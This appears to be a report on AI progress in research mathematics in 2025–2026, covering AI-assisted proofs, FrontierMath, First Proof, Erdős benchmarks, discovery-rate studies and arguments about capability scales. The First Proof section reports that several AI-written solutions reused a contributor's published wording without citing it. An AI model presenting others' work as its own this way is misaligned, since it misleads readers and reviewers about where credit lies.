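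The certificate covers Riemann's original statement. Alpöge's code proves the generalized hypothesis, which extends it to a whole family of related functions.

Human help was much greater here than in August. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Although Alpöge wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," the proof is a poor example of what a layperson could get from a one-line request.

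Almost nobody understands the proof yet. Alpöge is still absorbing the mathematics, and described an AI-written version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, as unreadable "slop." Specialists could not make sense of a short note Alpöge wrote to explain the broad argument. One told Quanta Magazine that only the Lean proof gave them reason to take it seriously. After a first look, Tao thought that the argument used the full power of the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields.

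A rival proof showed the value of the machine check. Also on November 20, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but readers who used AI models reported problems within about eight hours of its posting.

### Linear programming and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Four days later OpenAI released solutions to two open problems in linear programming. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) called them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of every nutrient.

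Existing efficient algorithms for linear programming may need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. OpenAI's model found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Smale had included the question of whether such an algorithm exists in his list of problems for the 21st century, alongside the Jacobian conjecture, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

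The possible plans form a many-sided solid in a high-dimensional space, and the simplex algorithm, the oldest practical method, moves along its edges from corner to corner. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture, and the disproof passed verification in Lean. Some solids therefore have corners that no short path connects, so a method that only follows edges cannot always be fast, and the new algorithm has to reach the answer another way.

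### What changed within a year

The GPT-5 paper and the Riemann proof are dated exactly one year apart. The table shows how the main results between them compare.

| Result | Age of the problem | Known human part | Do mathematicians understand the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's new results (November 2025) | Various | Experts guided the model and checked the proofs | Yes |
| Unit distance (May 2026) | 80 years | People rewrote the finished proof | Yes |
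| Share of zeta zeros (August) | Decades | A layperson encouraged the model | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | About 90 years | Earlier human methods, to a disputed extent | Partly |
| Quasi-Riemann (October) | More than a century | Apparently very little | Yes |
| Riemann (November) | 167 years | An expert guided the model for months | Hardly at all |

The difficulty of the problems changed most. Bubeck estimated that an expert would have needed days at most to make GPT-5's improvement. No such estimate is possible for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of experts had failed to prove. Even if one regards Alpöge as the senior partner, no one had proved it without AI.

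The amount of human help did not fall steadily as models improved. The quasi-Riemann result seems to have needed less help than GPT-5's modest results, but the Riemann proof needed months of an expert's time. The amount of help probably depends as much on the problem as on the model. An expert can also use a better model to attempt something harder, as Alpöge appears to have done, instead of doing less work.

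The largest proof was harder for people to read, but AI proofs did not become less readable in general. In 2025 an author could read a page of GPT-5's algebra and confirm it, while machines had to do all the checking for the Riemann proof. Experts were able to work through the quasi-Riemann and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs, which shows that AI can still settle a major question in a form that people can follow. Size seems to be the main obstacle, and Alpöge intends to write a proper version after simplifying the argument.

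### Whether older models could have done the same

Erik Hoel called the unit distance result historic but doubted that it showed any new ability. In *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argued that a company that credits a discovery to a better model must show that its older models could not have made it. Otherwise, the success may be due to better prompts, a longer search through many problems, or one problem that happened to be easy for AI.

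The mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, a publicly available model, to reproduce the disproof. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for a few profound ideas and then had it develop one of them. Hoel argued that the new model's only proven advantage was that it did not need to be told the problem had a solution. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model made such discoveries easier.

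The hint was more valuable than it looks. Mathematicians had trusted Erdős's judgement, and some suspected that this had sent them in the wrong direction. A model told that the conjecture is false can search only for counterexamples. But Hoel was right that one could automate the hint by running a model twice, once assuming the conjecture is true and once assuming it is false. This would roughly double the computing cost, which is not much for a famous problem.

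The objection therefore does count against using the unit distance result as evidence of a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't show that the ability was old. GPT-5.5 Pro came out only a month before the announcement, and it scored nearly 12 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hoel conceded that some earlier version must have been unable to produce the proof, and that nobody knew which.

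Hoel also asked why, if models were so close to such results, they weren't solving many more problems. Within six months, they were doing so. There was no sign of the slow plateau that Hoel considered possible even for mathematics, in which models produce many papers but little of value.

This answers the question but not the whole objection. The later results could have come from better models or from companies starting to spend heavily on mathematics. In explaining its Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI cited both a "step change" in its internal model's performance and the rumours that prompted it to try.

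Two cases come close to the comparison Hoel wanted. Buckmaster and Alpöge were about as able as anyone to get the most out of the models available before September, which in Codex meant mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked for almost a year and reached closely related theorems in August. OpenAI's internal model then took less than four days. This is some evidence that better models made the difference, but the agents also had far more computing power and may have been helped by information that the approach worked.

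Anthropic also tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis more than once. Claude failed in August, improving a bound instead, but succeeded in November with Alpöge. The model may have improved between the two attempts, but the prompts also changed from a layperson's encouragement to an expert's guidance. Alpöge's months of work may well have begun before the August result came out, so the two attempts are not a clean before-and-after comparison of the model.

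Better models are still the more plausible main cause. Many of the October results needed only a single prompt, so expert prompting can't explain them. People had also been giving Erdős problems to every new model since 2025. To find out how much of the change came from the models, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same problems, prompts and budget.

### What the reports leave out

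Companies seldom report failures. OpenAI partly did so for its September effort, disclosing that its system had worked on all six Millennium problems then open. It announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. If it had published only that proof, readers could not have known about the other five attempts. Anthropic also reported 650 failed ideas, though they came from an attempt that ended in a publishable result.

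These results were produced on very different budgets, so comparing them mixes the models' ability with how much their owners were willing to spend. The Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, while the 31 million output tokens behind the new bound on zeta zeros would cost about $3,000 even at $100 per million. GPT-5 Pro took 17 minutes to improve the step size for gradient descent.

Companies also tend to try their strongest models, often before release, on the most famous problems. The reported problems would have become more impressive during 2026 even if only the companies' ambition had grown. Because the announcements often don't identify the model, outsiders can't match a proof to a benchmark or index score.

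The way results are announced makes all this harder to judge. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June 2026, warns that press releases and blog posts often lack the information needed for scientific evaluation. Machine-checked proofs don't supply this information, because they don't record the failed attempts, the cost or the advice people gave.

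*How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that AI companies may also be making discoveries that they don't disclose, especially about algorithms that would help them build better models. A cheaper way to train a model is worth more to a company if its rivals don't know about it, whereas a solved mathematical problem is worth announcing at once.

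## Success rates on fixed sets of problems

Announcements of solved problems don't show how often AI succeeds, because they leave out most of the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A success rate can be measured if someone chooses the problems before any model tries them and publishes every result. Giving the same problems to each new model then shows how the rate changes over time.

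A fixed set can also settle other doubts. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao cited undisclosed costs, expert guidance and overlap with the existing literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them. An organizer who runs all the tests can control the budget and exclude human help, but overlap with the literature is harder to exclude and depends on the choice of problems.

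### The 2025 Olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* gives its model's score as 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In 2024, AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved four of that year's six problems.

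Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that solving these five problems was only incremental progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems from 5 to 50. He rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Chen rated the sixth problem 50, a rating he has given to only two other IMO problems since 2000.

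No problem had a rating between 25 and 50, so a model that could solve problems rated up to 35 would have scored the same as one that could solve them only up to 25. The result therefore ruled out little besides extremely rapid progress.

Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each company could submit only one solution per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. The public model Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved the problem rated 25, but only when it could choose the best of many attempts. Calling this progress "incremental" understates its value for research, since one wrong step can invalidate a long proof.

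Epoch AI later rated problems from the IMO and two American contests on a common ten-point scale. The ratings give a rough idea of how well GPT-5 and competing models performed in 2025.

| Difficulty | Problems | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME problems 1 to 13 | Several models above 95% |
| 6 | AIME problems 14 and 15 | GPT-5 highest, at 69% |
| 7 | Easier Olympiad problems | At least one success on every problem |
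| 8 | Medium Olympiad problems | The gold-medal models solved both from the 2025 IMO |
| 9 | Hardest Olympiad problems | No successes |

GPT-5 solved every level 6 problem at least once in four attempts, so its failures at that level came from inconsistency. The success rate of zero at level 9 is much less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI had only three problems that hard. A model that could solve half of all such problems would still fail all three one time in eight.

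### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, consists of unpublished problems that have definite answers and are much harder than those in the school contests. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 48 research-level problems. The best score at the time was about 5%. By September 2026 the best score was 97.6% on a revised version of the set. OpenAI rounded this to 98% when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

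| Model | Released | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Revised | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Revised | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

GPT-5's scores were near the low end of this rise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run and eight over two runs, including one that no other model had solved. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a solution to one more problem that no earlier model had solved.

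The largest jump in the table, from 38% to about 75%, coincides with the change of version. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed twelve, together more than 40% of the original collection. The errors had apparently caused correct answers to be marked wrong. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the standard GPT-5 scored 22% on Tier 4, while the more powerful GPT-5 Pro had scored 13% on the original set. Different test settings may explain some of this difference, but the revision probably accounts for part of the jump.

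The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to check whether the rise was even. GPT-5 has an index score of 150 and scored 22% on Tier 4, while Claude Fable 5 has an index score of 162.5 and scored 88%. Together these give the steepness of Tier 4:

steepness = [ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) − ln(0.22 ÷ 0.78)] ÷ (162.5 − 150) ≈ 0.26

With that steepness, the formula predicts that a model with GPT-6 Astra's index score of 169 would score about 97.5% on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The match is partly luck, because missing one more problem would have reduced the score to about 95%, and the index itself includes mathematics benchmarks. Still, a special leap in mathematics isn't needed to explain the last part of the climb. On a benchmark this steep, a model needs only about 11 more points of general ability to go from 20% to 80%, which takes about seven months at the pace between GPT-5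 and GPT-6 Astra.

Individual companies progressed less evenly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026, but a few months later Claude Fable 5 held the record.

The rise also can't have come only from models more consistently solving problems that were already within reach. Epoch AI's *AI in math* cites an October 2025 analysis in which models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once, and less than 70% were within reach of the models of the time. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3. Corrected errors may account for some of that gain, but the newer model could probably solve problems that the older ones could not have solved in any number of attempts.

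OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. This access does not seem to have inflated its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. OpenAI has all the problems in the easier tiers but not all the solutions. The model scored 52% on the problems in those tiers whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

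### Unpublished research problems

Models can reach a correct FrontierMath answer without a complete proof. First Proof, a project run by the mathematicians Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, tests whether models can also write the proof. The problems come from the research of mathematicians who have solved them but have not published the solutions, so each problem is known to be solvable and no model can copy the answer.

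The first batch, in February 2026, was informal. Participants ran their own tests, and OpenAI acknowledged that its attempts were not a properly controlled evaluation. For some problems, people picked the best of several answers. For the second batch, the organizers ran every system themselves, with 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). At least two specialists graded each solution without knowing which system had written it.

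First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that coordinate calls to public models) built by academic teams. The table shows the results for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and ProofCouncil, the most successful harness, in the latest two batches (First Proof, 2026).

| | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| OpenAI's model | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |
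| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| Solved by at least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The gain of two problems is weak evidence on its own. If both systems had a true success rate of 60%, chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about one time in four. The problems also differed between batches. The fall in price is clearer, since GPT-6 Astra solved more problems than its predecessor for less than a third of the cost.

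In the second batch, one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees, but none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. The referees also found that solutions often explained routine steps in detail but covered the hardest one only briefly. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof the contributor had already published for a similar case. Several solutions reused its wording without citing it, which would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* concluded that the models were becoming useful but remained deeply flawed assistants.

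Citations had improved by the third batch, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate ones. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists a system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The system solved none of the problems, at a cost of about $2,000. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out ten months earlier. Epoch AI had measured a gap of only about four months between open-weight and closed models on general benchmarks. A model can therefore be close to the frontier on general benchmarks but much further behind in research mathematics.

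### Sets of unsolved problems

First Proof can't show how often AI solves problems that people have tried and failed to solve. In January 2026 Epoch AI launched a benchmark for this, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The launch post, *FrontierMath*, noted that AI had already solved several Erdős problems, but that outsiders could not easily tell how significant those problems were or how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the new set as a denominator for such results. Mathematicians contributed the problems and helped sort them by importance.

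AI solved the first of them in March 2026. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, it was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019. Brian had tried several times to solve it and had rated it "Moderately Interesting," which sounds like the lowest category. A solution would be worth a paper in an ordinary specialist journal.

The set has 50 problems, each with its own checking program, so it includes only questions that one can answer by producing a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial. A model can't solve a problem if no such object exists, and Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of the problems. If a model scores low, one therefore can't neatly sort its failures into problems that were too hard for it and problems that were impossible.

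Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, avoided this by asking for proofs in Lean. Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them as the most difficult and interesting of 652 open problems. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

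Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra initially solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude Fable models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more, for a total of five. This cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. Astra solved some problems consistently, disproving one in all six attempts, but others depended on luck, with one success in three attempts.

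The score of two out of 68 probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because the model had to formalize its proofs within the same budget. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

Two months later, 17 of the 68 conjectures in the same set had solutions as of October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's mass release of results on October 6. Bloom had estimated that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

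*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number of problems tried for that release, which earlier announcements lacked. The next table shows it alongside the results on Erdős problems. The first row comes from a run that Adamczewski and Bloom cite as earlier work.

| Problems attempted | Conditions | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | Automated search for Lean proofs | 9 (2.5%) |
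| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 (3%) |
| The same 68 | GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts | 5 (7%) |
| The same 68 | Anyone, by October 29 | 17 (25%) |
| About 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's model, October release | 372 at least partly (9%) |

Of the 372 results in the last row, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Full solutions were therefore about 6% of the problems attempted. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. The computing power for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, so this success rate did not require anywhere near the thousands of agents used for the Navier–Stokes proof.

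These rates measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The first row includes minor variants of problems, Bloom picked the 68 problems for their difficulty, and OpenAI posed its own 4,000. OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, which shows how much the rate can change with the choice of problems and the conditions.

Even so, these success rates count against the more extreme claims. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would have solved about 99% of current open questions by the end of the year. At the end of October, 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open. But three months is a very short time in which to resolve a quarter of such a list.

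### Solution rates on older lists

All of these sets are too new to show how quickly people solved problems before AI. For METR's August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush used older records that could show this. They chose January 2026 as the month when AI's effect might first become visible, and compared the slope of each series before and after it. They counted discoveries by both people and AI, because a model could do a lot of work without raising the total rate of discovery.

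The comparison was visual, not a formal statistical test, and AI agents collected and analyzed the data. The finding of a likely acceleration in mathematics rested on weak evidence, partly because there was almost no data from the three most famous lists. Those lists have changed considerably since then.

| List | Problems | Solved at METR's count | Solved by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
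| Hilbert (1900) | 23, split into 28 parts | 12 | 13 |
| Smale (1998) | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Millennium Prize (2000) | 7 | 1 | 3 |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the Navier–Stokes result on September 8, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Both are also on Smale's list, as is the fast algorithm for linear programming. The Riemann hypothesis is part of Hilbert's eighth problem too, and its proof is the first dated solution on Hilbert's list since 1998.

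Smale's list now provides much stronger evidence of acceleration than METR had. People solved four of its problems in the 27 years to 2025, and AI helped solve another four in 2026. If solutions arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of four or more in eleven months would be well below one in 10,000. The 2026 solutions were not independent, since the same two companies produced all four, but the old rate clearly no longer applies.

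The count of Millennium problems uses the date of the proof, not the award of a prize. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said the Riemann announcement was of "enormous historic significance" but that rigorous human understanding would be hard to reach. The prize rules require broad acceptance as well as correctness, so the institute's own list may lag behind this count by years.

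Famous lists are also biased, because companies use their best models on them. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, gets far less publicity. According to Cunningham and Rush, 17 of the questions had been solved by August, 13 of them in 2010 or earlier, and none by AI. The list's solution rate is hard to interpret because records of when problems were added are missing, but it gave no evidence that the acceleration had reached all areas of mathematics.

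The full Erdős list is large enough to measure progress, but its dates are unreliable. Bloom's website shows when he changed a problem's status, which can be decades after someone solved it. Cunningham and Rush instead used the years of the cited papers and found that solutions had already become more frequent in 2024, which they could not explain. The frequency rose again in 2026, when many solutions were credited to AI. Comparing 2026 with the average of earlier years would wrongly attribute the whole increase to AI.

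### Software flaws and optimization records

The acceleration was much clearer in software security, where Cunningham and Rush counted newly reported vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in widely used programs.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11 times |
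| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5 times |

The share of flaws credited to AI varies. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's reports mention AI, although Microsoft has linked the larger volume to AI. The most serious flaws increased less than the others. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of known flaws that attackers had exploited rose by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of reported flaws rose by 45%. Attackers can exploit a flaw months or years after it is reported, so the gap may narrow.

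By contrast, progress did not clearly accelerate in any of the seven series of optimization records, including the one for the chess engine Stockfish. Gurobi, a program that solves complex planning problems, became 13%, 9%, 13% and 1% faster in its four releases from 2022 to 2025. Nobody has improved the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since October 2023.

AI contributed to two of the series without visibly changing their slope. One is a competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Improvements to software and methods have reduced the training time by an estimated 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for little of this. The other is a similar contest for image recognition, in which an AI system cut the record time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, not an unusually large step by historical standards.

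Cunningham and Rush propose four explanations for the contrast between the fields, and the existing records already help to separate them.

People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing them. If spending is the cause, giving the same model equal budgets in each field should produce similar gains over earlier rates. But the AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had used a great many tokens on the language-model competition with little result, which is some evidence against this explanation.

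AI may also suit some fields better than others, because of how companies train it or because of the tasks themselves. A fair test would give AI systems and human experts the same problems and compare how far each improves on the best known result. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the existing record on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. This makes it hard to argue that AI is bad at optimization in general. Records such as Stockfish's may be harder to beat because many people have spent years improving them.

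Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret, especially ones that would help them build better models. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders develop frontier models, which could slow public progress on training methods. But if secrecy were the main cause, progress on records with no commercial value to AI companies should have accelerated, and progress in chess engines has not.

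Poor data could hide an acceleration as well. Gurobi publishes its speed gains once a year, so nothing that happened in 2026 would have appeared by August. Its next release will provide a test. Stockfish has frequent and precise data, because a tester plays 20,000 games between each new version and the same opponent, so an acceleration should have been visible.

A count of vulnerabilities rises with every flaw that someone finds, however minor, but an optimization record changes only when someone beats the best result so far. AI could therefore be making many useful improvements to ordinary programs without affecting a record that experts have already pushed close to its limit. Researchers could test this by counting improvements across a large sample of ordinary software, or by counting only the most serious vulnerabilities. If the contrast then mostly disappeared, the choice of measure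 would explain much of it.

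## How steady growth can produce sudden results

Modest gains in benchmark scores and a sudden run of solved problems can come from the same underlying progress. Solving a hard problem requires a certain level of ability, so a small gain near that level can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. People also disagree about how large each gain was, partly because no scale of AI ability has equal units.

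### Why the size of a step depends on the scale

Gregory Lewis (2026) makes the fullest argument about scales in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Calling a new model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement. Unlike degrees Celsius, exam marks don't have equal units. A pupil with six marks out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but it doesn't follow that the pupil is 50% better.

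A benchmark score measures success on a set of tasks, which is related to the ability people care about but not the same as it. A loose relationship is enough to rank models, but comparing the sizes of the gaps between them requires an almost exact one. For example, a coach can time a football player's sprint precisely, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

Lewis argues that none of the usual measures of AI meets this standard. Gains in a benchmark's percentage score depend on which questions it happens to include. Prediction error, which pretraining reduces, has exact units but resembles reaction time in people, since reacting twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as intelligent. An older online comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, adds that a forecaster can't use a smooth line for prediction error to predict which ability will appear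 next.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets its units from the logistic curve it uses to relate ability to benchmark scores. When its developers tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead, it fitted the scores about equally well. A rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95% under the logistic curve, but as more than three times that gain under the straight line.

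Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because the overall picture would stay much the same. A bigger problem is that researchers design benchmarks to separate current models, and the index estimates the properties of the benchmarks and the models together. If progress slowed but each new benchmark distinguished models within a narrower range of ability, the index could still rise in a straight line. To tell this apart from steady progress, the method has to assume that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, whether the benchmark tests chess puzzles, science or coding, and Lewis doubts that assumption.

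The same problem could affect the acceleration of 2024. Benchmarks released since then are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning that reasoning models are good at. METR's task set combines a collection of very short tasks with longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models had mastered the short ones. The index and the time horizon may therefore both show the acceleration partly because the kinds of test used for each changed.

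Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may be steeper, and the index already accounts for that. In a discussion of the post, Lewis guessed that the acceleration would still appear with a different curve, and would weaken only mildly if models were scored on benchmarks that predate them. Nobody seems to have tried scoring models that way, though it would be a fairly direct test.

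### Straight lines and exponential curves

Steady gains in ability can produce exponential growth in time horizons, even though time horizons are measured in a real unit, minutes. This is because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. On METR's tasks, each gain of about six percentage points in a model's total score doubles its time horizon.

Treating the time horizon as proportional to ability leads to an odd conclusion. Lewis uses figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain would make Opus 4.6 a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5.

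A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve of time horizons may therefore describe the same progress. If five index points correspond to one doubling, as they did when the index came out, a model that gains ten points a year also quadruples its time horizon every year:

| Year | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 140 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 150 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 160 | 64 hours |

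The same growth looks steady in the middle column and explosive in the right-hand column. In chess, likewise, a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a strength that determines the odds of winning, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in strength. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* applies this to AI by treating a task as an opponent whose strength is its length. A model with a time horizon h then completes a task of length t with probability h ÷ (h + t), which is METR's curve with a steepness of 1.

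### What survives without equal units

Comparisons of order and timing don't need equal units. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, made an argument similar to Lewis's six months earlier and listed what benchmarks can still do. They can roughly rank models, show when a model first passes a milestone, and measure how many months one group of models is behind another. Most evidence about open problems is of this kind. The date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on the choice of scale, and neither does the number of problems solved on a list fixed in advance.

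Lizka and Lewis disagree about time horizons. Lizka counts them among the measures with natural units, along with the profits an AI agent makes. Lewis prefers economic figures, because a dollar of revenue matters in itself. But natural units don't make a trend safe to extend. One commenter on Lewis's post noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on trend, it would match the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

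Another commenter replied that temperature scales are not obvious either. Thermometers based on gas pressure and on electrical conductivity agree exactly only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree. Engineers accept a scale if it helps them predict the results they need, and they keep checking that it does. By this standard, the ECI did well for almost two years, during which 13 record-setting reasoning models in a row scored within about two points of its trend line.

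This is a good defence of the index as a forecasting tool, but it doesn't show that each point on the index represents an equal gain in capability. Replacing every ECI score with the matching time horizon, and the straight line with an exponential curve, would give the same forecasts, so their accuracy supports the trend on either scale.

Epoch AI makes the stronger claim that a change in the index's slope means faster or slower progress. That goes too far if "progress" means general ability, because stretching part of the index's scale can create or remove a bend in the trend line. Forecasters still had to take the 2024 acceleration into account, but the claim that ability has grown "2.3 times as fast" since then depends on the index's units.

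### How a small gain can bring a problem within reach

An open problem adds a threshold, because an attempt either solves it or doesn't. A simple model uses the ECI's formula with a steepness of 1. If C is the AI's ability and D is the problem's difficulty, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(D − C))

and the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

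The table shows what happens as ability rises towards a problem's difficulty.

| Distance to the problem (D − C) | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.005% | 4% |
| 9 units | 0.012% | 12% |
| 8 units | 0.034% | 28% |
| 7 units | 0.09% | 60% |
| 6 units | 0.25% | 92% |
| 5 units | 0.67% | Above 99% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The AI would score practically zero throughout on a benchmark that gave it one attempt at each such problem. But a company that could afford 1,000 attempts would go from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

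How long this takes depends on how quickly success rises with ability. With the steepness of 0.26 calculated earlier for FrontierMath Tier 4, five units in the table equal about 19 ECI points, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months apart. Nobody has measured the steepness for open problems, but if it is similar, growth at an ordinary pace could move a problem from the top row to the bottom one in about a year.

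More attempts can also substitute for ability. In this range, making 2.7 times as many attempts has nearly the same effect as gaining one unit of ability, so making 1,000 attempts instead of one has about the same effect as gaining seven. A larger budget or cheaper computing can therefore produce a sudden result without any improvement in the model.

### Why repeated attempts need a reliable checker

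A thousand attempts are useful only if someone can find the correct one. At a distance of seven units, about one proof in 1,100 would be right, and the others might look convincing. Checking 1,000 proofs at one a day would take a specialist around four working years. If the specialist wrongly accepted 1% of the bad proofs, they would accept about ten false proofs for each correct one.

Lean removes most of this work. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a company can generate attempts until one passes, and people then only need to check that the formal statement is the right one. Calculations serve the same purpose when the answer is a counterexample that anyone can verify. Repeated attempts help much less in work without such a check, such as business planning, where no program can pick out which of a model's 1,000 plans would succeed.

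The formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts if they fail for the same reason. In METR's data, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed more often than they would have if the attempts were independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem five units away requires an idea the model never produces. The chance of success in 1,000 attempts is then about 50% instead of above 99%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%. Making the attempts differ more from one another reduces this problem.

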